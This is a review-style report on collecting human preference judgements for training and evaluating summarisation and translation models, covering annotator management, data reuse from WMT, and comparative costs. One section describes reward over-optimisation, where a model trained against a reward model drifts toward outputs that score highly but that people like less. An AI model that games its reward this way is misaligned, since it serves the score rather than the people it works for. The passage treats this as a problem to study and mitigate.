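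The researchers also built their own website. Each annotator had a profile, so the team could send different work to different people. The site had separate pages for each type of question and space for annotators to explain a choice or object to a question. For the comparison task, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, then marked their preference on the nine-point confidence scale.

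Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The team used the answers to see which annotators disagreed with each other, and used the disagreements as teaching material. As a result, 1,000 to 2,000 of every 10,000 judgements add few new pairs to the dataset.

The researchers occasionally judged pairs as well, to see how often each annotator agreed with them. They calculated how confident each annotator had to be to match the researchers' answers about 80% of the time, and used only answers above that confidence level to choose between reward models. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. The team kept good annotators for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

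Annotators' standards can also drift as they gain experience or as new people join. Most batches therefore included comparisons between a reference summary and one from an early model, the same model each time. If annotators began to choose the model's summary more or less often, their standards had probably changed. The rate at which they chose it stayed roughly constant, but this check could miss a change that affected only other kinds of pairs, such as two good machine summaries.

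Asking annotators to compare summaries may itself have reduced drift. In an early version of the 2019 project, annotators instead rated summaries from 1 to 10, and their scores shifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output.

After these changes, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way choices, which is about 0.54 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.17 in 2019. The researchers' agreement with each other barely changed, at 0.46 and 0.48, so the annotators had probably learned the researchers' standard rather than been given a much easier task. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and numbers of options, and the second left out ties. It also can't show which of the many changes helped most.

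Copied summaries no longer won so easily either. Simple ones did poorly on Reddit posts, although annotators still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. This time the researchers could find out why, by reading the explanations for the 20 of 143 cases in which an annotator had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, often because their writers had assumed that readers would see the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The annotators therefore had good reasons for choices that would otherwise have looked like the mistake of 2019.

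Stiennon and colleagues describe their procedure as expensive. The training data took thousands of annotator hours and a significant amount of the researchers' own time. They could not afford to pay people to write summaries for a similar number of hours, so the project doesn't show whether that would have produced a better model for the same money. Adding a task required more preparation. Before annotators could rate summaries on separate qualities, the team judged examples, wrote new instructions and ran a trial.

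### Why the judgements go out of date

A reward model learns from the outputs that annotators have seen. Training then changes the writing model, which starts to produce kinds of output that nobody has judged. For example, if annotators usually preferred summaries with a precise figure, the reward model may learn to score figures highly, and the writing model may then fill its summaries with numbers. Annotators never rejected such summaries because none existed when they did their work.

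Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models to optimise the reward model's score more and more strongly. People liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimisation they liked them less, even as the scores kept rising.

Developers can slow this down by penalising the writing model for moving away from its starting point. Both OpenAI projects trained it on an adjusted score:

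R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( p_trained(y | x) / p_start(y | x) )

Here r is again the reward model's score, and the two values of p are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model would write output y for source x. β sets the penalty's strength. In the main runs of the 2020 project it was 0.05, so a summary lost about 0.35 points if the trained model was 1,000 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. A large penalty keeps the outputs close to those that annotators have judged but limits how much the model can improve.

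A project can also make more use of its old judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to judged outputs that the current language model is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting provides little information about outputs unlike any that people have judged, so a project may still need new judgements.

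OpenAI's 2020 project trained its reward models on a growing collection of pairs. The totals below are sums of the paper's counts for each type of pair, and the last total is slightly lower than the published figure of 64,832.

| Stage | Judgements available | Added since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 |
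| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 |

About half of the comparisons added last were between two summaries by the same newly trained model. These pairs were among the hardest in the project, and even the researchers agreed on only about 65% of them. New judgements may therefore become less reliable when they are most needed.

The same thing happened on a larger scale at Meta. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected over a million comparisons of chatbot answers in 14 weekly batches. Each new batch used better models, and the share of pairs that annotators considered nearly equal rose sharply. But annotators became more efficient with practice, which offsets some of the cost.

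*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides more recent evidence that judgements of chatbot answers go out of date. Its reward models correctly predicted only about 55% to 60% of the choices in later batches of one type of chat data, compared with 50% for guessing. A model whose training data included the latest batch reached 74% on that batch. Adding new batches didn't noticeably improve accuracy on older ones, which suggests that each batch contained different information.

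How much a project gains from collecting judgements during training depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 judgements of the starting model's output worked about as well as 5,000 collected during training. When they trained summarisation models on 60,000 judgements, annotators preferred the model trained with continuous collection for about 65% of source texts. A reward model for translation can go out of date in the same way, but these experiments don't show how quickly.

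### Batches or continuous collection

In the 2019 project, annotators judged new summaries while the model was still training. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them and paused training whenever too few answers had arrived. By the halfway point, annotators needed to have supplied three quarters of the judgements that were outstanding when training began. The software retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

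This kept the data current but made the project fragile. A fault in one part of the software stopped everything, and Scale had to adapt its quality checks to very short deadlines. By the time Scale identified an annotator whose work was poor, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers.

In one of the story experiments, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what annotators liked least. Because they had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else. The run was unsupervised while the researchers slept, and they found the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested that any annotator should be able to stop a run.

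Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgements in batches instead, and the 2020 project did this. The team sends out a large set of pairs, checks the answers, retrains the reward model on everything collected so far and then trains the writing model. It collects judgements of the new outputs only after that training.

Batches give researchers time to find bad work, but they are slow. In an invented example, 20 annotators each work six hours a day and take four minutes per pair, so together they judge 1,800 pairs a day. A batch the size of OpenAI's last addition would take them nearly ten working days, so the writing model could not be updated for nearly two weeks. The 1,000 requests in a continuous queue would take them about half a day.

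Smaller batches are a compromise, because more frequent updates improve the results but each one requires training new models on all the data so far (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). The paper proposes adjusting the existing models as judgements arrive instead. This saves computing time, but a project with human annotators would still have to catch careless answers before using them for training.

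Companies that buy judgements also have to fit their research around a supplier's timetable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. Buyer and supplier use the first weeks to refine the instructions, and the buyer can expect to throw away more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

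The buyer's training software and tests have to be ready before the first delivery. Otherwise the team can't tell the supplier what to change, and the judgements become outdated while the team catches up. The team may not be able to delay the work, because suppliers schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. The textbook reflects practical experience with general language models rather than a controlled study, but these problems would affect summaries and translations alike.

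### A translation project run through a vendor

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes how Apple organised MQM judgements for 70 language pairs, counting each direction separately. Apple adapted the guidelines of Freitag and colleagues and designed mock-ups of the interface. An outside vendor built the interface on its own secure platform, recruited and trained the annotators, managed the work and checked its quality. Apple's team stayed in direct contact with the vendor to settle questions about the guidelines.

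Annotators had to be fluent in the source language and have native-level command of the target language. The vendor paid them the market rates of their own countries. For rare language pairs, it hired linguists when it couldn't find professional evaluators. Each language pair had 50 to 200 segments, most of them several paragraphs long, and 3 to 26 annotators.

The vendor ran two independent rounds for every language pair, with a different person judging each segment the second time. This doubles the number of judgements, but it can reveal problems that a single round would hide. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between the rounds was close to zero or negative. A language model's scores matched one round much better than the other, so Almaghout and colleagues suspected that something had gone wrong in one of them. The scores don't prove which round was faulty, but the team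 can use them to decide where to look.

Agreement was low in most other languages too. Only three language pairs reached an alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, and all three were translations into English from Russian or Chinese. The researchers doubt that this threshold is realistic for such detailed work.

Agreement was lowest when neither language was English. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that annotators for these pairs may have lacked expertise or training, and describe most of the pairs as low-resource, meaning little translated text exists. But all 32 pairs are drawn from eight widely spoken languages, and they include German to French and Spanish to Italian. A shortage of bilingual people can hardly explain the results for those two. An established protocol and a professional workforce save a team much of the preparation, but they don't guarantee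 consistent judgements.

### The extra work for summaries

Summarisation and translation projects both need clear instructions, tested annotators, a suitable interface, some items that several people judge, and someone to answer questions. They also need to collect judgements repeatedly if they use them to train a model that keeps changing. Apple's project only evaluated translations, so its simpler schedule is weak evidence of what a translation project for training would require.

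Summarisation adds the work of agreeing on a standard. OpenAI's researchers had to judge summaries and discuss disagreements before they could write useful instructions, then explain individual choices to annotators. Apple's team, working on translation, could start from a published list of errors and their severities. OpenAI's project also needed written interpretations of the summaries, because a summary has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the source.

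Some of this effort comes from OpenAI's decision to have annotators judge summaries as its researchers did. A project to learn what ordinary readers prefer could leave out much of the training. But weak annotators would then be harder to identify, because someone who disagrees with the researchers might be careless or might just want something else from a summary.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested making the task less ambiguous by asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still accept that each has found a real one. Summarisation annotators would then work more as translation annotators already do, although researchers can't always tell from reports of individual problems which of two summaries is better.

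Translation projects are hard to organise in their own way. Once OpenAI had a trained group of English speakers, it could use them for every batch of Reddit posts. Apple's vendor had to find qualified people for 70 language pairs, and everyone working on the other pairs could miss a problem in one, such as English to Thai.

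## Why are there more ready-made human judgements for translation?

Translation researchers hold a shared evaluation every year and publish the human judgements it produces. The closest equivalent for summarisation stopped in the early 2010s. A new translation project can therefore start from a large stock of existing ratings and turn many of them into preference pairs. A summarisation project can draw on a few separate datasets, some of them large, but most cover news or Reddit posts and contain ratings of outdated systems.

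### WMT's yearly evaluation

WMT has held its main translation task since 2006. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) invited teams to take part in the 21st iteration. The organisers pick documents that are new to the systems, and in 2026 teams had two weeks to submit their translations. The organisers add translations from online services and popular language models, hire people to judge the results, and release the judgements.

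Several groups have reasons to keep this going. Teams get an independent human evaluation of their system and a paper at the conference. According to WMT (2026), partners including Google, Microsoft, Tencent and several universities and language institutes sponsor the test translations and the human evaluation. WMT (2026) also uses the same human annotations to provide the correct answers for another task, for programs that detect translation errors.

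Kanojia, Lo and colleagues entered a system in 2026 and later counted what the organisers had released. Their paper, *In the Blind* (2026), gives these totals:

- 23 annotation campaigns, the same number as the language pairs on WMT's list
- 102,060 annotation items, not counting tutorials and attention checks
- 561,481 marked errors, about half of them major
- 48 translation systems
- 383 annotators, none of whom supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations

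The items include short pieces of software text, whole video transcripts, news, social media threads, teaching material and fact-checking articles.

The coverage is uneven. The release has scores for Kanojia and colleagues' own entry on all 198 documents for English to Japanese, but on only 25 for English to simplified Chinese. Annotators judged different systems on different subsets, so two systems may share few segments from which to form pairs. The data is free only for research, so a company that wants to train a commercial model on it has to ask the original owners.

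Outside WMT, human evaluation of translation is less common than these numbers suggest. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the main language-technology conferences of 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. Most of the available judgements exist because WMT collects them, rather than because translation researchers generally do.

Pearmut is free software for collecting such judgements, and WMT used it in 2026. It comes with the main scoring methods, tutorials and attention checks, so a team doesn't have to build its own website as OpenAI did for summaries. Zouhar and Kocmi asked five researchers to set up a small evaluation with Pearmut and four other tools. They needed 11 minutes on average with Pearmut and 19 to 25 with the others. Two of the five couldn't get Appraise, WMT's previous tool, to work. The test was small and Pearmut's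 developers ran it, but shared software like this clearly removes some of the preparation.

### How WMT's methods changed

WMT has changed how it collects judgements several times, each time addressing a weakness in the previous method. In the early campaigns, annotators ranked several translations of the same sentence. A ranking shows which translation is better but not by how much, and the number of possible comparisons grows quickly, with 20 systems forming 190 pairs. From 2017, annotators instead scored each translation from 0 to 100, so the work grew only in proportion to the number of systems.

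Those scores became less useful as systems improved. When Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that crowd workers barely distinguished professional translations from good machine output, WMT began to collect MQM annotations from professionals. But MQM is expensive and covered only some language pairs. The 2024 data has MQM annotations for three pairs and scores for nine from ESA, which is quicker and doesn't require MQM specialists. In 2026, WMT planned to show annotators several translations side by side, using the contrastive version of ESA that Zouhar and colleagues had found faster.

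Because of these changes, the existing judgements aren't uniform. A crowd worker's score of 80 in 2018 and an ESA annotator's score of 80 in 2026 come from different procedures, so a project should build each preference pair from scores in the same campaign.

### Turning ratings into preferences

Two rated translations of the same segment make a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred output. No annotator has to look at them again. If WMT has scores for ten translations of a segment, they form 45 pairs. These pairs give a reward model overlapping information, as do comparisons that share a reading. Ten translations have about 3.6 million possible orders, so all 45 pairs together carry at most 21.8 bits of information.

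The smooth English version of the German clinic's notice left out the exception for school holidays, while the stiff version was complete but awkward. Suppose a third version is both complete and fluent, and annotators give these invented scores out of 100: 90 for the third version, 82 for the stiff one and 45 for the smooth one.

Scores contain errors, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better translation. In most of the contrastive ESA tests, two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by about 20 points on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution and a different person scores each of two translations, the error in the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 25 points. The last column below uses this figure to estimate how often the scores would put the translations in the right order if the true gap were the one shown.

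| Pair | Gap in points | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent over stiff | 8 | 63% |
| Stiff over smooth | 37 | 93% |
| Fluent over smooth | 45 | 96% |

The first pair is little better than a guess. The estimate improves if the same person scores both translations, because a strict annotator is strict with both and that part of the error cancels out.

In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) therefore set a minimum gap when they converted WMT's ratings. For scores out of 100, they used only pairs at least 25 points apart and treated closer translations as equally good. On the same assumptions, ratings would put two translations with a true gap of 25 points in the right order 84% of the time, which is close to the earlier estimate for a single choice between two of OpenAI's summaries.

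For MQM, they set the minimum gap at 0.1 points, the deduction for one minor punctuation error. They argue that MQM is fine-grained enough for such small differences to matter. But MQM annotators overlook errors, and one missed error can reverse which translation is preferred. If the annotator marks every error, the smooth clinic version loses 5 points and the stiff version loses 1. If the annotator misses the omission, the smooth version loses nothing and is preferred by 1 point, ten times the minimum gap.

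A high minimum also has a drawback, because it removes the close comparisons that a reward model will have to make once the writing model has improved. Gooding and Mansoor saw something similar with summaries, where a reward model trained only on the highest-agreement pairs judged content less well than one trained on a mixture.

Some translation projects still ask for preferences directly. For *FiRE* (2026), six systems translated each sentence into Chinese, and three annotators judged all 15 pairs of translations on several criteria. They declared the fewest ties when judging overall quality. The researchers suggest that differences are clearer when all aspects of a translation are considered together.

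### What a model can learn from old ratings

Tan and Monz wanted a program that scores translations as people would. Most earlier programs of this kind learned to predict the human rating itself. ReMedy instead learns from pairs, like the reward models for summaries, with a small change to the loss:

−log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) − m )

Here m is a margin that grows with the gap between the two human ratings. The wider the gap, the further apart the model's own scores must be to achieve the same loss.

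The researchers also had to limit the scores. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the model kept raising all of them during training, until they averaged about 17. Penalising scores above 3 or below −3 raised the model's average accuracy on the 2022 test data from 65.9% to 72.9%. Tan and Monz think translation is especially prone to this problem because two translations often differ only in a small detail, which the model then exaggerates.

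For the 2022 test, ReMedy was trained on WMT data from 2017 to 2020, and its progress was checked on data from 2021. The next table compares it with COMET and MetricX, two programs trained to predict ratings. The system-level figure is the share of pairs of systems that the program ranked in the same order as the MQM annotators did. The segment-level figure is the same share for pairs of individual translations, with ties included.

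| Program | Size (parameters) | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22-DA | 0.5 billion | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| ReMedy, same starting model as COMET | 0.5 billion | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| MetricX-XXL | 13 billion | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| ReMedy, largest version | 9 billion | 91.2% | 58.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of pairs against ratings, because both programs started from the same language model. Learning from pairs improved results by 3 percentage points for systems and about 1 for segments. The largest version was much better at ranking systems, but no better than MetricX on single translations. The result on single translations matters for training because a reward model has to compare individual outputs. On the ESA part of the 2024 data, ReMedy was slightly worse than its rivals, mainly for English to Hindi and English to Icelandic.

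Tan and Monz also used ReMedy as a reward model, in place of xCOMET, another scoring program. They used it to pick the better and worse translations for training a 13-billion-parameter translation model. The trained model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two test sets, and four other automatic scores rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points. These gains are small, and human judges didn't measure them. Still, the experiment shows that ratings collected to compare old systems can help train a new one without anybody judging its output.

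### Treating the human translation as the winner

Huge numbers of texts already have a professional translation, and these are an even cheaper source of preference data because nobody has to rate them. *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (2024) describes a reward model that learned to score the human translation above a machine translation of the same text. The researchers chose this method because a large set of human comparisons is hard to collect, especially for rarer languages. They report that training with the reward model improved translations, including in language directions that this training hadn't covered.

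The method assumes the human version is better. If the machine's version is just as good, the label is no better than chance, and the reward model may learn to recognise a human style instead of quality. The 2026 WMT results show that the assumption is now only partly safe. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis, translations that people wrote from scratch still came first overall. But the rank of machine translations that people had corrected depended on how the scores were averaged. They came eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every segment counted equally, and second when every document counted equally.

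The type of text also matters. Kanojia and colleagues' entry consisted of machine translations that a program selected from a pool, with a few corrected by a language model. On 295 segments of software text, it scored 0.3 points higher than translations that humans wrote from scratch, well within the margin of error. On spoken material, it scored 14.3 points lower. Labelling the human version as the winner would still be reasonable for speech, but would add a lot of noise for software.

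The supply of new human translations at WMT is also shrinking. Ten of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues worked on had no reference written or corrected by a person.

For summaries, the shortcut of labelling every reference as the winner can produce more wrong pairs than right ones. In OpenAI's 2020 project, annotators preferred the largest trained model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. References by careful writers would work better, since annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues usually ranked the human summary first. But someone would have to write those summaries for the purpose, whereas professional translations already exist because readers and customers needed them.

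### MT-Pref: pairs that a program chose

*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) presents MT-Pref, a set of about 18,000 preference pairs in 18 language directions. A scoring program, not people, labelled the pairs. The researchers chose the program based on professional linguists' judgements of a small sample.

For that sample, one linguist rated five translations of each of 200 English sentences into German, and another did the same for Chinese to English. Each saw all five versions together and took 10 to 11 hours for the 1,000 ratings. Five translations form ten pairs, so each linguist's ratings cover 2,000 pairs. About 10% of pairs were ties for German and 25% for Chinese, leaving roughly 1,800 and 1,500 preferences, at 20 to 26 seconds each. Even OpenAI's fastest book summaries took 1.8 minutes per comparison. The translation pairs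 overlap more, though, and many of the gaps between scores were probably small.

The best scoring program combined two versions of xCOMET. The translation it ranked first was the linguist's favourite, or tied for favourite, 47% of the time for German and 49% for Chinese. These rates are less impressive because ties allow several favourites. Based on the researchers' counts of how often each system came top, a random pick would succeed about 26% of the time for German and 39% for Chinese. For Chinese, always choosing Google Translate would have succeeded about 57% of the time, more often than the program.

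For the dataset, up to six systems translated about 1,000 texts per translation direction. The translation the program ranked highest became the preferred output, and the one it ranked lowest became the rejected output. Because the gap between best and worst is large, these labels are more reliable than one would expect from the 47% figure. But nearly half of the rejected translations came from a single system, NLLB, so a model may partly learn to avoid the traits of NLLB's output.

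Before training on MT-Pref, a 7-billion-parameter translation model ranked the translation the linguists judged best above the one they judged worst in 53% of cases. After training, it did so in 59.5%. But training it only to imitate the preferred translations achieved 58.5%, so the rejected ones added little on this measure.

Scoring programs also miss errors that people would catch. When Kanojia and colleagues used two such programs to choose among translations, about 150 of the 3,277 selected documents were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. A bilingual annotator would reject these at once, but in a dataset like MT-Pref they could end up as the preferred output.

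MT-Pref also depends on WMT, since programs like xCOMET were trained on WMT's human ratings. Its 18,000 pairs extend those older judgements to new texts rather than adding new human judgements.

### What exists for summaries

Summarisation once had a campaign much like WMT. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) from 2001 to 2007. It then ran a general summarisation track at its Text Analysis Conference (TAC) from 2008 to 2011, and one on biomedical papers in 2014. Teams summarised the same news articles, and NIST's assessors judged the results for content and readability.

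Since then, most judgements have come from single projects. The main public collections are *SummEval*; OpenAI's Reddit comparisons; RoSE, the dataset from *Revisiting the Gold Standard*; and *SEAHORSE* (2023), which covers six languages.

| Collection | Date | Texts | Size | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC and TAC | 2001–2011 | Mostly sets of news articles on one topic | Dozens of topics in a typical year | NIST assessors |
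| *SummEval* | 2020 | 100 news articles | 1,600 summaries, each with eight people's ratings | Three experts and five crowd workers per summary |
| OpenAI's Reddit data | 2020 | Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | Trained contractors |
| RoSE | 2022 | News and chat dialogues | About 22,000 annotations of 28 systems' summaries | Mainly crowd workers |
| *SEAHORSE* | 2023 | News and how-to guides | 96,000 summaries, six questions each | Paid raters |

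*SEAHORSE* has nearly as many rated summaries as WMT's 2026 release has annotation items, although one item may contain several translations. Translation has more ready-made judgements mostly because WMT adds another large set every year, with current systems and new texts.

The summary collections are also harder to combine, because only OpenAI's consists of preferences and the others have to be converted. The 16 summaries of each article in *SummEval* form 120 pairs, or 12,000 in total before ties are removed, but they all concern the same 100 articles. A reward model could learn a lot about those articles without learning much about what matters in other texts. *SEAHORSE* raters mostly answered yes or no, so two summaries will often tie on a question, and someone has to decide whether conciseness matters more than covering the main ideas. RoSE measures how many facts from a reference a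 summary contains, which is a poor guide to the quality of a summary that selects different but equally good facts.

No general summarisation campaign on WMT's scale seems to have replaced DUC and TAC. Specialised tasks still take place, for example on plain-language summaries of biomedical papers. Summarisation may also be gaining a small place at WMT. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes one entry on summarisation and question answering, submitted to a task on following instructions in many languages.

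Translation's campaign may have lasted partly because teams can more easily share the task, since they can translate the same document and broadly agree on what counts as correct. The organisers of a general summarisation campaign have to choose one reader and purpose for everybody, which makes the judgements less useful to teams with other readers in mind. This is an inference from how the two tasks work, and funding and the interests of particular organisers may have mattered as much.

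### Why old summary judgements lose value

Summary ratings from 2011 or 2020 mostly cover mistakes that current systems seldom make. Many DUC and TAC systems built summaries by copying sentences from the articles, and annotators could mark them down for abrupt jumps or unclear pronouns. The systems in *SummEval* predate the large chatbots. A reward model trained on such data sees many examples of clumsy or false summaries to reject, but few where it must choose between two fluent, accurate summaries that select different facts.

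The texts are a second limitation. News articles usually put the main point first, and Reddit posts are short, so a reward model can learn little from either about what belongs in a summary of a contract, a meeting or a patient's record. WMT's main task, formerly called the news translation task, now also covers speech, social media and software.

The references are also dated. Many news datasets use the highlights that journalists wrote to accompany an article, but annotators often prefer a model's summary. Judgements based on how closely a summary matches such a reference may therefore give a system a lower score for improving on it. Neither better references nor new judgements of old summaries would solve the first two problems, because the summaries are out of date.

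Translation judgements also become outdated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report on WMT's previous campaign, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Because WMT runs every year, its organisers could respond with harder texts and new annotations in the next campaign. A summarisation team that finds its data too easy usually has to pay to replace it.

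## When is translation as hard to judge, and where do other generation tasks stand?

Translations are about as hard to judge as summaries when the translations are close to professional quality, when annotators have to judge a whole document, or when style matters as much as meaning. Summaries of short, everyday posts can even be easier to judge than translations. Chatbot replies, long answers and stories are more like summaries than translations, because there is usually no source text that determines what they should contain.

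### When few clear errors remain

Popov and colleagues developed a protocol called RATE for translations of near-professional quality. Thirteen professional translators used it to judge English-to-Russian output from seven leading systems, along with one human translation. They assigned each error one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 (something even a native speaker might overlook) to 5 (critical). They then gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

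The professionals took a median of 6.3 minutes per translated segment, and 14.4 minutes for news. The in-house evaluators using ESA took about 2.5 minutes per segment, so the professionals needed 2.6 times as long. They also marked 40% more errors, but spent some of the extra time choosing categories and giving a second score.

At that pace, judging two translations of one segment takes 12.6 minutes and costs $5.26 at $25 an hour. OpenAI's annotators took 4 minutes to compare two summaries of a book passage, which costs $1.67 at the same rate. But the translators saw eight translations at once, which form 28 pairs, so a project that can use every pair pays for only about 1.8 minutes per pair.

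The careful judgements also didn't produce a clear winner:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |

The human translation beats Dubformer only if accuracy counts for less than about 51% of the total. When the researchers converted the same annotations into MQM-style scores, the human translation fell from first place to third. For an annotator, choosing the better translation is therefore much like choosing between two accurate summaries, because the answer depends on what the reader values.

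Most of the remaining errors were errors of form, such as grammar and fluency. The professionals marked 3.0 of these per segment and 1.6 errors of meaning, though the errors of meaning were more serious on average. The source text helps less with errors of form, because the annotator has to decide whether a phrase sounds natural.

The study covered one language pair and used different people for each protocol. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among those judged, though it ranked fifth of eight by average score.

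Annotators also disagree about whether a good translation has any errors at all. Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of MQM annotation from WMT's 2023 data, which consists mostly of long segments. If two annotators each called 100 segments free of errors, they would agree on only about 10 of them. The researchers suggest that people often disagree about whether a small blemish counts as an error in a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs. They expect such minor errors to matter more as systems improve, because the best systems will differ mainly in those errors.

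Annotators agree much more easily when a fault is obvious. In WMT's 2025 data, annotators judging translations into Egyptian Arabic reached an alpha above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the annotators consistently gave them zero.

Annotators who disagree about individual errors may still agree on which system is better. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators judge translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators marked 17, 23, 26 and 48 errors in the same 41 sentences. But when they compared two systems on other texts, all four gave DeepL a higher average rating than Microsoft's translator. This was an easy comparison, because DeepL had about 13 errors on average and Microsoft's translator had 43.

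The same study suggests that annotators often don't need the source. Picinini and Castilho classified 325 of 333 reported errors as visible in the translation alone. However, they did so afterwards, when they already knew what the errors were, and the list would not include an omission that all four translators missed. The translation of the German clinic's notice, for example, reads smoothly, so a reader without the source can't tell that it leaves out the school holidays.

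### Whole documents

Translation judgements are cheap partly because annotators can score one segment at a time. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores reflect how well a document holds together. They made incoherent documents by combining segments from different systems' Korean translations of the same English text. Korean is a good test because translators must keep forms of address and names consistent across sentences.

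Ten professional translators judged 3,070 translated segments in three conditions, using ESA, which produced 18,420 judgements in total:

| What annotators saw | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Single segments without context | 85.56 |
| A document translated by one system | 86.11 |
| A document mixed from several systems | 86.93 |

The differences are well within the 3-point limit the researchers had chosen for treating scores as equivalent. Annotators also marked about as many errors in the mixed documents as in the coherent ones.

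People can notice the inconsistency when asked about it. In a separate test, three raters saw two versions of the same six segments and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent version in 87.3% of trials, with an alpha of 0.73. Kim and colleagues conclude that ESA gives annotators no suitable place to record what they notice. A mixed document isn't necessarily a worse translation, and the study covers only one language pair, but training on segment scores evidently can't be relied on to make a model consistent.

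To learn about consistency, a project has to ask about longer passages, and then translation loses its cost advantage. At the pace of OpenAI's book project, comparing two summaries of a 4,800-token report takes 21.5 minutes and costs about $9. A translation is about as long as its source, so annotators have much more to read. For a source of L tokens, at the same 240 tokens a minute and with 1.5 minutes to decide, the times in minutes are

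two translations, without reading the source: 2L / 240 + 1.5

two translations and the source: 3L / 240 + 1.5

For the same report, the translations alone take 41.5 minutes, which costs about $17 at $25 an hour. With the source included, the time rises to 61.5 minutes and the cost to about $26.

Long translations may not match their source segment by segment, because a language model that translates a whole document at once can merge, split or skip sentences. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that matches the sentences again before scoring them. When the researchers deleted 10% of the sentences from translations, the program reported an average of only 5.8% without a match. They also found that many open-weight models (models that anyone can download) omitted and added much more material as texts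 got longer. An annotator checking such a translation would have to search for missing content, much as with a summary.

### Literary translation

Novels are long, and their style matters. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine translations. For each of two books, a reader read an excerpt of about 7,600 words in one translation, answered questions, then read the same excerpt in the other and said which version they would rather continue. After a day's break, they compared the two versions in passages of about 300 words.

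Two readers judged each book. The table shows how often they made the same choice, along with AC1, another chance-corrected measure of agreement.

| What the readers compared | Same choice | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole excerpts | 40.0% | −0.12 |
| All short passages | 63.7% | 0.36 |
| Short passages, leaving out those marked as similar in quality | 72.2% | 0.55 |
| Short passages where both readers found one version significantly better | 79.5% | 0.67 |

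For whole excerpts, the two readers agreed on 6 of 15 books, which is no better than chance. With so few books, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. For short passages, with near-ties excluded, agreement was 72%, the same as in OpenAI's data on Reddit summaries, which also left out cases of indifference.

Readers earned $110 per book for about four hours' work, and the study cost about $4,000 including bonuses and platform fees. It produced 30 preferences between excerpts and 772 between passages, at an average of about $5 each, three times the cost of each book-passage comparison above. The readers also highlighted good and bad phrases and explained their choices, which a project that needed only preferences could leave out.

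The preferences contained some signal. Readers chose the human version for 522 of the 772 passages, and the share of choices that went to the machine ranged from 4% to 88% depending on the book. But readers' beliefs about who had written each version may have influenced their choices. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they believed that the excerpt they preferred was the human one, although they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17. They may have favoured the version they took for human, or assumed that the better one must be human.

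Short literary passages cost much less to judge. For *Learning from Many Voices* (2024), 48 translators compared pairs of English translations from French and briefly explained each choice. They earned $40 for about an hour of work, and each task contained 30 comparisons. If a task took an hour, each comparison took 2 minutes and cost $1.33. This is close to the $1.08 per pair that proofreaders earned for judging news summaries, so literary text isn't necessarily expensive to judge unless people have to read long passages.

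### Ratings from shoppers

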